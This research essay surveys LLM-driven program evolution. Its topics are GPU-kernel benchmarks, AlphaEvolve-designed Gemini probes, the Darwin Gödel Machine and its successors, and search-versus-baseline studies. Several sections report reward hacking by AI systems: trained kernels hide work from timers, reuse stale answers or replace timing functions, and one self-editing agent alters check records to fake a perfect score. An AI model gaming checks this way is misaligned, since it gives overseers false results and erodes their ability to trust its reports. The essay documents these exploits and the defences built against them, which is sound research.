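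In the third task, the output hardly changes with the input. Other tasks have outputs so small that errors fall within the permitted tolerance. If every correct value lies between −0.01 and 0.01, and the evaluator accepts errors of up to 0.01, a kernel that returns only zeros will pass.

The list of compromised tasks includes 19 of the 100 single operations and about 70 of the 100 sequences, most of them only because a language model judged the reference code inefficient. Some of these tasks may be usable, so 1.49 is not a precise estimate of the true speedup on the full set. Still, the average depended strongly on which tasks were included.

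Lange and colleagues therefore built a new benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests each kernel with several input shapes and starting states. It also covers the backward pass, which calculates gradients during training. Their search made forward calculations up to 2.5 times as fast, with smaller gains on backward ones. The language models cost about $5 per kernel. Each search had optimized speed for only one input shape. On new shapes, the kernels for two simple operations lost some of their advantage, while the kernel for a ResNet block kept it. FunSearch's packing rules were similarly tuned to the item sizes used to score them.

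*The FM Agent* (2025) also tightened KernelBench's numerical tolerance from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-4}$. After several outside teams reported flaws in the benchmark, its developers changed the problem sizes and added more varied random inputs (Scaling Intelligence Lab, *KernelBench v0.1*).

### An exploit learned in training

*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used KernelBench to train a language model. The system shows the model two earlier kernels with their speedups and asks it to compare them and write a better one. The new kernel's speedup is the reward used to adjust the model's weights. A rewarded exploit therefore changes the model itself and can reappear on many tasks, whereas in the AI CUDA Engineer an exploit could spread only through the examples in later prompts.

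The first training runs produced similar false speedups. A GPU can process several queues of work, called streams, at the same time. KernelBench's timer measured only the main stream, so work on other streams could continue after the timer had stopped. Of the 250 kernels that the model produced, 82 used extra streams in this way. The average speedup appeared to be 18-fold, although the calculations were no faster than before. Li and colleagues changed the timer to wait for every stream. They found that prompt instructions alone did not solve the problem.

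Exploits continued after this gap was closed. Some kernels solved a smaller problem than the one they were given. Others stored an earlier answer and returned it when a new input occupied the same place in memory. This occasionally passed because the correct answers for the two inputs were similar. GitHub users noticed another exploit, in which the kernel returned a placeholder and did the calculation only when the evaluator checked the answer, after the timing had ended.

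Li and colleagues concluded that such exploits cannot be anticipated before training, so they added defences that do not depend on knowing the exact flaw. When a reward jumps, a second language model examines the code, with the three most similar known exploits as examples. The system also limits how much any single result can influence training:

$$r_{\text{smooth}}=\text{clip}\left(\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma},\,-1.5,\;1.5\right)$$

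Here $r$ is the speedup, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards. If the mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.2, a false speedup of 18 counts no more than a speedup of 1.5. An undetected exploit still receives the highest possible reward, but it no longer outweighs all the other rewards.

They also tested correctness on 1,000 random inputs instead of five, and ran the old and new kernels in random order for 30 minutes. If a speedup exceeded 3x, they repeated the measurement on another GPU.

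With these changes, the final average speedup was 3.12 and the median was 1.42. The average still depends heavily on a few tasks. The largest speedup was 120, and without that task the average would be about 2.65. Li and colleagues also kept the diagonal-matrix task, where their kernel was 64 times as fast as the reference, and presented it as a leading example.

The choice of baseline also matters for more typical tasks. On whole networks, CUDA-L1's median speedup was 1.94 over ordinary PyTorch but only 1.13 over one setting of PyTorch's compiler, which fuses operations automatically. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) similarly found that the models it tested rarely beat the compiler when arithmetic was the bottleneck. They did better against ordinary PyTorch when fusion could reduce memory traffic.

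### Measuring against the hardware

One way to avoid a weak baseline is to compare a kernel with the fastest time the chip could possibly achieve. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, did this for 235 problems taken from 124 AI models. SOL stands for "speed of light", engineers' name for the limit set by the hardware. A kernel has to do its arithmetic and move its data, and even if it does both at once, it cannot finish before the slower of the two:

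$$T_{\text{SOL}}=\max\left(\frac{\text{arithmetic operations}}{\text{operations per second}},\;\frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{bytes per second}}\right)$$

For one kernel from the language model Jamba, moving the 126 MB of data would take about 0.016 milliseconds on NVIDIA's B200 chip. The arithmetic needs 0.06 milliseconds, so the kernel cannot run in less time than that.

If a candidate takes time $T_k$ and an already optimized baseline takes $T_b$, the score is

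$$S=\frac{T_b-T_{\text{SOL}}}{(T_k-T_{\text{SOL}})+(T_b-T_{\text{SOL}})}$$

A kernel scores 0.5 if it matches the baseline's running time, 1 if it reaches the fastest time the chip allows, and 0 if it is incorrect. With a limit of 50 microseconds and a baseline of 100, a kernel that takes 75 scores 0.67 and one that takes 60 scores 0.83. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the speedup over PyTorch had almost no correlation with how close a kernel came to the limit. Some kernels were ten times as fast as PyTorch but took more than ten times as long as the chip's limit.

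The limit also helps to detect exploits, even when nobody knows the best possible kernel. If a kernel appears to beat the limit, either the measurement or the limit is wrong, and Lin and colleagues treat this as a reason to investigate. Georgiev and colleagues similarly recognized AlphaEvolve's exploit in the triangle-density problem because its score was better than a proven optimum.

It cannot catch every false speedup. In the example above, a kernel that really takes 100 microseconds but hides 40 of them from the timer would score 0.83 without appearing to break the limit. The gap between ordinary code and the limit often leaves a lot of room for such false gains. *SOLAR* (2026), which describes the tool that calculates the limits, reports that ordinary PyTorch averages 54.6 times the limit on KernelBench's whole networks. The tool can also set the limit too high, because it considers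 the shapes of the inputs but not their values. In the softmax task, for example, it would probably count all the useless arithmetic, so the kernel that used a constant would seem impossibly fast even though it is correct.

Before publication, Lin and colleagues ran an optimizing agent on every problem and removed those where it could gain speed from an ambiguity in the task. Their checks still flagged 14.5% of the agents' submissions as exploits. This is one of the few published figures on how often exploits occur, although it leaves out any the checks missed. Some submissions hid work from the timer or reused old answers, as in CUDA-L1, and some replaced the timing function itself.

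One false speedup looks more like a programming mistake than a deliberate trick. The kernel recorded a sequence of GPU operations to replay them quickly. The first run calculated the right answer, but a mismatch between two software libraries left the recording empty. The kernel passed the correctness test, and the timer then measured replays that did nothing.

The benchmark's defences include fresh inputs for every run, checks that the timing functions are unchanged, a language model that reads the code, and human review of any kernel proposed as a new baseline. Some of the benchmark's rules also exclude legitimate techniques. For example, Lin and colleagues banned extra streams entirely, and accept that this will make a few legitimate kernels slower.

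### Searching with a cheaper evaluator

Careful measurement takes time, which limits how many candidates a search can try. One response is to use a language model to predict which kernels are worth timing. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) tested how well models could pick out changes that made a kernel at least 1.25 times as fast. Such changes made up 9% of the cases, so a random ordering would have an average precision of about 0.09. The best unmodified model scored 0.20. That is good enough to decide which kernels to time first, but the search still needs a GPU to confirm the speedups.

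DuoDiscover, a Google system, goes further by searching for a fast substitute evaluator as well as solutions. *Discovering Bandwidth-Efficient Prefetchers to Shrink the Cache Hierarchy* (2026) adapts it into DuoArchitect, which designs prefetchers, the chip circuits that load data before the processor needs it. Saving time matters even more here because a full simulated test of one design takes over a day. DuoArchitect evaluates designs in three stages. During the search, it simulates the same collection of programs as the full test but runs only a tenth as many instructions.

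A substitute like this lets the search try about ten times as many designs with the same amount of compute, but it can also rank them wrongly. The shorter simulations gave misleading results on programs recorded at Google because the simulated chip had too little time to warm up, so the researchers made those simulations three times longer. If they had missed the problem, the search could have favoured designs that did well only in the first moments of a program. This would have resembled the meta-overfitting in the search that produced Lion.

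If the system chooses its own substitute for the full test, it may pick one that agrees with the full test on every design tried so far but fails on new kinds of design, which are what a successful search produces. If the system is rewarded for rapid progress or for finding an evaluator that uses little compute, it may also choose a test that is easy to pass. Regular checks with the full test can reveal this, provided the search cannot influence them.

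As a safeguard, DuoArchitect lets the agent that directs the search see only the files of the current run, so it cannot look up official scores or copy untested code from one worker to another. The agent can still change the weights given to three measures of speed and rank all the earlier designs again. This is useful when the right balance is unclear, but people have to fix the final criterion separately. Otherwise, the search could appear to improve because the definition of a good design has changed.

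## Searches that design AI components and coding agents

Searches can design parts that affect an AI system's behaviour, as well as faster kernels, which only make it cheaper to run. Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that flag harmful requests to Gemini. The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves the code of an agent that writes software. Both searches use a language model to edit programs and rank the results by a single number. The coding agent can attempt any programming task, whereas a probe can only classify text.

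### Why a probe fails on long texts

Google wants to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Having a second language model read every request might double the cost of running Gemini. A probe is far cheaper because it reuses numbers that Gemini has already computed. For each token (a word or part of a word), a middle layer of the model produces a list of numbers called activations, and the probe is trained to recognize attacks from these. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job.

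They gave AlphaEvolve a known design, the attention probe, as its starting program. A small network first converts the activations for token $j$ into a shorter list $y_j$. The probe then computes

$$f=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\sum_j e^{\,q_h\cdot y_j}\,(v_h\cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{\,q_h\cdot y_j}}$$

and flags the text if $f$ is above a threshold. Each of the $H$ terms, called heads, is a weighted average over all the tokens. The product $v_h\cdot y_j$ measures how suspicious a token is, and $e^{\,q_h\cdot y_j}$ sets its weight. Training determines the vectors $q_h$ and $v_h$.

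When a probe averages over all the tokens in a long text, a short attack can have little effect on the result. Suppose an attention head gives one suspicious token 1,100 times the weight of any other. That token has 92% of the total weight if there are 100 other tokens, but only 0.12% if there are 900,000. An attention probe trained on short texts missed 88% of the attacks in very long prompts, including whole codebases. Adding long texts to the training data solved most of this problem but cost 22 times as much. The researchers therefore wanted a design that could learn from short texts and work on long ones.

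### What AlphaEvolve found

The evaluator trained each candidate on short texts, then tested it on other texts, some of them long. The search tried to minimize

$$\max\big(200\,F_{\text{ordinary}},\;40\,F_{\text{long}},\;6.7\,F_{\text{security}},\;4\,M_{\text{short}},\;4\,M_{\text{long}}\big)$$

Each $F$ is the share of harmless texts that the probe wrongly flags, measured separately for ordinary requests, long texts and legitimate cybersecurity questions. Each $M$ is the share of attacks it misses. Flagging 0.1% of ordinary requests counts as much as missing 5% of attacks, because nearly all real requests are harmless. Only the largest term matters, so a candidate could not make up for failing on long texts by doing very well on short ones.

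One run produced about 2,500 designs. Early on, AlphaEvolve replaced the average with a maximum, as the researchers had also done in a design they call MultiMax:

$$f=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_j\,(v_h\cdot y_j)$$

The evolved version also learned a weight for each head. With a maximum, one very suspicious token counts as much among 900,000 others as among 100. The drawback is that a long harmless text is more likely to contain a token that looks suspicious.

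The best design from the end of the run was more complicated:

$$u_j=(W_1y_j)\odot\text{softplus}(W_2y_j),\qquad f=w\cdot\big[\max_j u_j,\;-\min_j u_j\big]$$

Softplus turns any number into a positive one, so the second factor of $u_j$ acts as a gate that scales each entry of the first up or down. The probe then takes the largest and smallest value of each entry across the text and combines them using learned weights. AlphaEvolve also added two penalties to training, one that pushes weights towards zero and one that reduces duplication among the rows of $W_1$.

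By the search's own measure, this closed about half the gap between the attention probe's test error and a perfect score. The improvement was smaller on the weighted average of error rates that the researchers later adopted, which fell from 3.53% to 2.53% on test data. The early design had already reached 2.87%, so about two-thirds of this gain came from the simple change that people had also thought of. The final design missed only 4.8% of attacks in long texts, but it wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless long texts, while the attention probe flagged none.

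The researchers' own best designs did about as well as AlphaEvolve's. One computes attention averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. Its test error of 2.64% was statistically indistinguishable from AlphaEvolve's.

The evolved design's advantage also disappeared on other data. Kramár and colleagues tested the designs on public datasets about subjects such as ethics and news, using a different language model, Gemma 2. The plain attention probe and the evolved one both had a median score of 0.983, where 1 means the probe ranks every positive example above every negative one. The training and test texts in these datasets were alike, so a design that copes with unusually long texts gave little benefit.

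The search's score used some long texts of a kind the rest of the study reserved for final testing, so the test was not fully held out. The researchers argue that the good results on other data make serious contamination unlikely, but those datasets did not test the move from short texts to long ones, where contamination would have helped most.

### The work of building the evaluator

Luck also affected the scores. Kramár and colleagues believe much of the early improvement came from selecting lucky training runs, and the evolved designs gained less on the final tests than during the search. The researchers reduced the noise by training each candidate several times, which is a more direct remedy than the ageing populations used in neural architecture search.

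They also encountered reward hacking while using AlphaEvolve and describe surprising failures of this sort as common. They recommend starting with a small run, checking measures that the search does not optimize, and finding out why these lag behind the score before scaling up. Larger runs often reveal new computing bottlenecks. They found AlphaEvolve promising for safety problems that people can reduce to one or a few numbers, but warn that building a good evaluator takes a lot of work.

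Late in the run, the best programs contained harmless but odd comments about obscure ideas such as "Holographic Attention". The researchers suspect these came from one of their prompts, which had asked the language model for a crazy idea that nobody else would think of.

### An agent that edits its own code

A coding agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the program that gives the model its instructions, runs the tools it calls and returns the results. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent edits its own scaffold. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* (2003), which introduced the idea of a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the change is useful. Such proofs are not feasible for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests.

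Their search started from one simple agent with two tools. One ran commands, and the other could view a file or overwrite it completely. Every agent used an existing language model whose weights stayed fixed. Each new agent then came from the following steps:

1. The search picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement to its scaffold.
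3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make that improvement.
4. The evaluator tests the new agent on coding tasks.
5. The agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

An agent with score $\alpha_i$ (the share of tasks it solves) and $n_i$ working offspring has a chance of becoming a parent in proportion to

$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

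The first factor favours high scores and the second favours agents that the search has not yet explored much. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 40% and has no offspring gets 0.27, so the search is nearly three times as likely to choose it. Every agent with an imperfect score keeps a weight above zero, so the search can return to a branch that looked unpromising.

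The scores came from two benchmarks. SWE-bench uses real problems reported in open-source Python projects, and an agent succeeds if its changes pass tests it has not seen. Polyglot has shorter exercises in six programming languages. To save money, the evaluator first gave each agent ten tasks and gave it more only if it did well enough. A run on SWE-bench still took two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350 on SWE-bench and $5 on Polyglot, where the agents used a cheaper model.

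### Gains and their causes

After the search had produced 80 new agents, the best score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. Among open-source agents that people had designed for the same language model, the best one with results checked by the benchmark's organizers solved 51.0% of the same tasks. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The smaller gain is the better estimate of the improvement, because most tasks in the full benchmark played no part in choosing the agent.

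A human programmer might have made many of the same changes. The evolved editor could show selected lines and replace a single passage, so the model did not have to rewrite whole files. Another change added a check on the finished work, which restarted the task if the agent had edited only test files. Later agents made several attempts at a task and used a language model to pick the best.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with parts changed:

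| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (search tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one bad edit could hold back every later agent. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

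Self-improvement, meaning that improved agents do the editing, accounted for 11 of the 30 points the system gained on SWE-bench. A version in which the original agent made every edit gained 19. The full run cost about $22,000, compared with $10,000 for that version. The ten-point gap on Polyglot is probably not just luck, since three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

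### Transfer, and a gamed score

An agent could raise its score by storing answers to particular tasks, because o1 had the hidden tests for the failed task when it suggested an improvement. But o1 was instructed to suggest changes that would help with any project, and Zhang and colleagues found no stored answers when they inspected the code.

They also tested the finished scaffolds in new settings, which is stronger evidence. The scaffold evolved on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on that benchmark from 19.0% to 59.5%, and o3-mini's from 23.0% to 33.0%. Without further changes, it scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved for that benchmark. An agent evolved only on Python exercises also did well in other languages.

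The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred less well. It scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points more than the original agent. With two Claude models in place of o3-mini, it improved Polyglot scores by little more than one point. Zhang and colleagues count this as generalization, but the gains are so small that much of the improvement from this run may have been specific to o3-mini. The agent evolved on SWE-bench may have transferred better because its tasks required edits across several files, which could have favored more widely useful tools.

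In a separate experiment, the researchers used the system to fix a fault in which the language model writes out the results of tools it never ran. They hid the checking code from the agents, but one agent still got a perfect score by changing the records that the check relied on, without fixing the fault. Another agent reduced the fault legitimately but got a lower score. The researchers report that exploits like the first agent's were more frequent when the checking code was visible. GenProg's deletion of the file of correct answers was a similar exploit.

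### Successors

Several other systems use the same idea, some with much higher scores:

| System | SWE-bench tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent (2025) | 17% to 53% | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | 20.0% to 50.0% | 14.2% to 30.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine (2026) | 56.7% | – |
| Mendel Gödel Machine (2026) | 78.3% | 50.8% to 93.3% |
| Hyperagents (2026) | – | 8.4% to 26.7% |

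These figures can't be used to rank the search methods, because the systems used different language models and different selections of tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists several of these figures and notes the change of model for the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

The Self-Improving Coding Agent appeared at about the same time as the Darwin Gödel Machine but has no comparable archive for exploring many branches. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the agent took 15 rounds to reach its result on 50 tasks, and that the tools it wrote for itself included a better editor and two ways of finding where code defines a name.

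The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how the search picks a parent, because an agent can be good at coding tasks and still produce poor offspring. The search scores each agent on the pooled successes and failures of that agent and all its descendants. An agent that solves 60% of its tasks but whose descendants solve only 30% is less likely to be picked than one that solves 50% and whose descendants solve 55%. The choice is partly random, so agents from branches with few results are still sometimes picked.

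*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) kept this method but gave the editing agent more evidence, since a single failure may come from a quirk of one task. The system can also show the agent its records from two tasks, or the record of an agent from another branch that tried the same task. If the other agent succeeded, the difference between the two records may reveal what to fix. The evolved scaffold nearly doubled the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the same scaffold reached 96.9%, though that score is partly due to the different model.

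In all these systems, editing an agent's code is itself a coding task, so getting better at the coding benchmark can also make an agent better at improving itself. Getting better at writing poetry would not help in this way. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that the Darwin Gödel Machine also depends on fixed, human-written instructions for deciding what to improve. They made these instructions editable as well.

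On Polyglot, the new system gained about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine. When predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, it reached 0.71 on held-out papers, while the unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine stayed at 0. This gap overstates the improvement, because the starting agent scored 0 for giving answers in the wrong format, and always predicting the more common outcome would score at least 0.5. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers adapted by hand reached 0.59, and the difference between 0.59 and 0.71 was not statistically significant.

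In a more informative test, the researchers took agents from earlier runs, froze the part that makes improvements, and had it spend 50 rounds improving an agent for a new task, which was grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine produced almost no gain, while hyperagents produced a large one. Some of what the hyperagents had learned, such as keeping a record of past results, helped improve agents in general. Zhang and colleagues caution that this does not show unlimited or accelerating improvement. The language model, the evaluator and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents all stayed fixed.

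Other successors change when the search happens or how it checks its results. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while it works on a problem. The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves a reviewer alongside the coding agent. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), the reviewer assesses the agent's work before the full Polyglot evaluation. This may save money, but a reviewer that changes with the agent could come to approve of the agent's mistakes. AIDE² accepts a change to itself only after an evaluation that the agent cannot see, which protects against some exploits.

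### How a narrow score can favour a general agent

The score for a coding agent is as simple as the score for a probe. The important difference is how many kinds of problem contribute to each score. A change that solves only one more task adds less than two percentage points to an average over 60 tasks, while a better code editor can help with all of them. AutoML-Zero's programs likewise learned from examples only when their scores covered many teachers.

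The agent's breadth came from its language model, not from the search. The model had learned from a vast range of text and code, so even the first agent could attempt any programming task, though it failed at most of them. The evolved scaffold made better use of the model's existing abilities and could do nothing without a model. The probe also depends on a language model, but it reduces what the model has computed about a text to one number. With new training examples it could detect a different subject, but it would still only classify text.

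Drexler expected strong optimization for a task to remove abilities that the task does not need. The language model here kept such abilities because its weights were fixed. The benchmark scores also did not reward removing unneeded abilities from the scaffold or saving resources. The higher-scoring agents cost more to run than the original, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones.

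A coding agent is also harder to check than a probe. Designers can measure how often a probe misses an attack or flags a harmless request, but a coding agent can run commands and change files in ways that no benchmark task covers. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could amplify a fault if the benchmark leaves out safety. They ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits and kept a record of every change. They also suggest including safety in the score, but their experiment with invented tool results shows how an agent can raise that score without becoming safer.

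## How much of the result comes from the search

When a program-evolution system sets a record, the result could be due to the evolutionary procedure, the language model that writes the programs, or the people who set up the problem. The source matters for judging how general the system is, because the three differ greatly in how many subjects they can cover.

### Removing parts of AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve's developers reran the system with parts missing on two tasks: finding matrix-multiplication methods, and placing as many equal spheres as possible around a central one. On the matrix task they tried five reduced versions:

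- Without evolution, the language model received the same initial program every time.
- Without context, the prompt left out the explanation of the problem.
- In the small-model version, a single small model wrote all the programs.
- In the one-function version, the search could change the formula that measures error during gradient descent, but nothing else.
- Without evolved prompts, the language model wrote no extra instructions for later prompts.

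They also ran the versions without evolution and without context on the sphere task. The curves plot the score, averaged over three runs, against the share of the computing budget used. Every reduced version did worse than the complete system.

This is good evidence that building on earlier programs helps, but it doesn't show that AlphaEvolve needs its islands and archive of varied programs, because none of the versions tested simply kept the best program and edited it.

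*CodeEvolve* tested a plain form of evolution on the task of packing 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The plain version matched the full system but needed more than twice as many evaluations.

*DeltaEvolve* (2026) examines how scores guide the model. Hiding the scores from the prompt mattered less than no longer selecting good programs to show the model. When the search showed it earlier programs chosen at random, performance collapsed, even though the prompt included their scores. Seeing good programs seems to help the model more than seeing scores does.

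### The user's advice and the choice of model

Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it, and that insightful advice in the prompt almost always led to significantly better results. This is their impression from many experiments, not a controlled comparison. Their clearest example is the Nikodym sets, where one sentence about what size was possible led to much better constructions.

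In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested the effect of advice in the prompt more directly, using ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system designed to need few attempts. ShinkaEvolve rejects new programs that are too similar to old ones and chooses among several language models. Its standard prompt for the circle problem suggests putting larger circles in the middle and names suitable optimization software. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt and in one of three with a minimal prompt.

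Six runs are too few to rule out luck. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) removed the hints and the starting code on the same problem, circle packing, and found no effect. Each of their runs on it tried thousands of programs, so such help may mainly reduce the number of attempts needed. On Erdős's minimum-overlap problem, removing the starting code made the results substantially worse.

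Reformulating the problem can matter more than either the prompt or the search. AlphaEvolve had lowered one bound in Fourier analysis from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and Gideoni and colleagues matched that figure with all three methods they tried. The researchers then rewrote the evaluator to cover a wider class of functions and make the score easier to optimize. With the same budget, all three methods reached 0.3482, a gain roughly 20 times as large as the one from searching the old formulation.

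The value of a better model depends on the problem. Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong model with one that cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. On a fairly easy problem, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls, so reaching the same result cost perhaps a tenth as much. On the Nikodym set problem, the cheaper model did not find the most elaborate constructions.

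### Simple methods against elaborate ones

Gideoni and colleagues also gave ShinkaEvolve and two much simpler methods, independent sampling and sequential sampling, a budget of $20 each on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. All three used the same prompts and the Gemini 2.5 family of models. Independent sampling generates many programs from scratch and keeps the best. Sequential sampling works in rounds, and each prompt includes a random selection of the previous round's programs that ran without errors.

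Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and independent sampling did so on four. The table shows results for four of the nine problems, and higher numbers are better in every row.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
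| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

None of the $20 searches came near the 593 spheres that AlphaEvolve found with an unknown but probably much larger budget. The study therefore provides little evidence about what elaborate search can add on hard problems with a lot of computing. Gideoni and colleagues could also afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem.

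The success of sequential sampling is hard to reconcile with *DeltaEvolve*, where choosing earlier programs at random gave very poor results. The difference may be because sequential sampling runs for only a few rounds, so it depends less on steady improvement.

Learning from earlier attempts mattered in a set of ten machine-learning competitions. Sequential sampling, which uses those attempts, matched or beat AIDE, a specialized system, in six of them, while independent sampling did so in only two.

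The researchers also tested searches for agent scaffolds that answer competition mathematics questions. The winning scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than ten points on new questions. All of them did worse than asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. Each scaffold's score during the search came from only about 100 answers, so the search mostly selected lucky scaffolds.

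Beck and colleagues tried the version missing from AlphaEvolve's tests. Their method, Hill Sampling, is hill-climbing with a language model in place of random changes. It keeps only the best program so far, samples 64 or 512 edits of it from the model, and switches to the best edit if it scores at least as high.

The experiments used open models with 20 to 32 billion parameters. On the circle problem, Hill Sampling reached 2.63598 in under five hours on eight GPUs, slightly above AlphaEvolve's result and better than repeatedly editing the original program. It also slightly beat AlphaEvolve on the minimum-overlap problem. On sums and differences of sets, it reached only 1.1095, and repeated sampling did about as well. Beck and colleagues tried adding several methods to encourage variety or combine programs, and found them all unnecessary.

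Editing a good program often works better than writing a new one, but more elaborate search methods are harder to justify. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) compares many harness designs and finds that none is best on every task.

### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) examined how much the number of runs affects such rankings. They tested OpenEvolve and two newer systems, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on five tasks. They ran each system 40 times on each task, with 200 programs per run, whereas most papers report one to three runs.

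The goal in the Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. AdaEvolve came first when each system had one run, but EvoX came first when each had 40. EvoX went from last to first on the Berkeley task of sending data between clouds. The team later found that EvoX's top program on that task had misreported its costs, so part of that rise may not be real.

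The best way to divide a budget also varied. With a tenth of the full budget on a task about serving language models, EvoX did best with four long runs, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 short ones.

In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), the same team then measured how many tokens each program takes to produce. Evolutionary search used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens per program, because the prompt has to include earlier programs, while independent sampling used only 4,000 to 6,000. Comparing equal numbers of programs therefore gives evolution about six times as many tokens.

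Suppose an evolutionary run generates 100 programs, uses 24,000 tokens per program, and has a 70% chance of reaching some target. An independent sample uses 4,000 tokens and has a 0.5% chance of reaching the same target. With either method, each program takes 100 seconds to evaluate.

| Method | Programs | Tokens | Evaluator time | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evolutionary run | 100 | 2.4 million | 2.8 hours | 70% |
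| Sampling, same number of programs | 100 | 0.4 million | 2.8 hours | 39% |
| Sampling, same number of tokens | 600 | 2.4 million | 16.7 hours | 95% |
| Best of five evolutionary runs | 500 | 12 million | 13.9 hours | 99.8% |

Evolution looks much better than sampling when both generate the same number of programs, but worse when both use the same number of tokens. Comparing the best of five evolutionary runs with one batch of 600 samples would put evolution ahead again, but it would have used five times as many tokens.

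Sampling does better at equal tokens, but it needs six times as much evaluator time. This hardly matters when a test takes seconds, but it would be decisive for chip designs that take over a day to test. The time limit for each program also matters, because many candidates are search programs. Beck and colleagues got a particularly large improvement from raising the limit from 5 to 20 seconds.

When Oved and colleagues compared the methods at equal token cost, evolution led by at most 5%, if at all, in 12 of 15 combinations of system and task. On the Heilbronn problem, it led by 23% to 28%. They conclude that the margin used to justify evolutionary systems is often an artifact of how costs are counted.

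Their figures support a milder conclusion. Comparing the methods at equal numbers of tokens instead of equal numbers of programs reduced evolution's average lead only from 9% to 7%. Removing an exploit made a far larger difference. One scheduling program appeared five times as good as the best independent sample, but it had scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions.

A lead of 5% can be important. On the circle problem, two of the systems beat the best independent sample by 4%. If their packings scored about 2.63, that sample scored about 2.53, far below the record of 2.634 that stood before AlphaEvolve. Evolution was still improving when the comparison ended. With another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, its average lead on three systems tasks was 30%.

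### Getting more from each call

*TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) extends OpenEvolve to make evolution more efficient. It asks the language model for several different programs in one reply, so that one prompt serves them all. It asks for more programs when the search stalls and fewer when it is going well.

TurboEvolve was compared with three other evolutionary systems on eight tasks, using two models, five runs each and equal spending on model calls. It came first in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and model. It also cost an average of 71% less than OpenEvolve to test the same number of programs.

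Generating several programs in one reply had a benefit besides sharing the prompt. On one problem, joint replies reached a bound of 0.331, while separate calls with the same prompt material and almost the same number of programs reached 0.347 (lower is better). This may be because a model that writes several programs together can make each one different from the others.

None of the three rival systems was a simple baseline like sequential sampling or Hill Sampling. TurboEvolve's best circle packing scores 2.63598, which matches the best from ShinkaEvolve and Hill Sampling to five decimal places. On this problem, better search seems to reach the best known answer more efficiently but not to find a noticeably better one.

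### What the edits contribute

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) analysed 121 runs of four open-source systems, with 100 rounds per run. On mathematical tasks, the best program was typically only six edits away from the starting program. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines that earlier edits had deleted.

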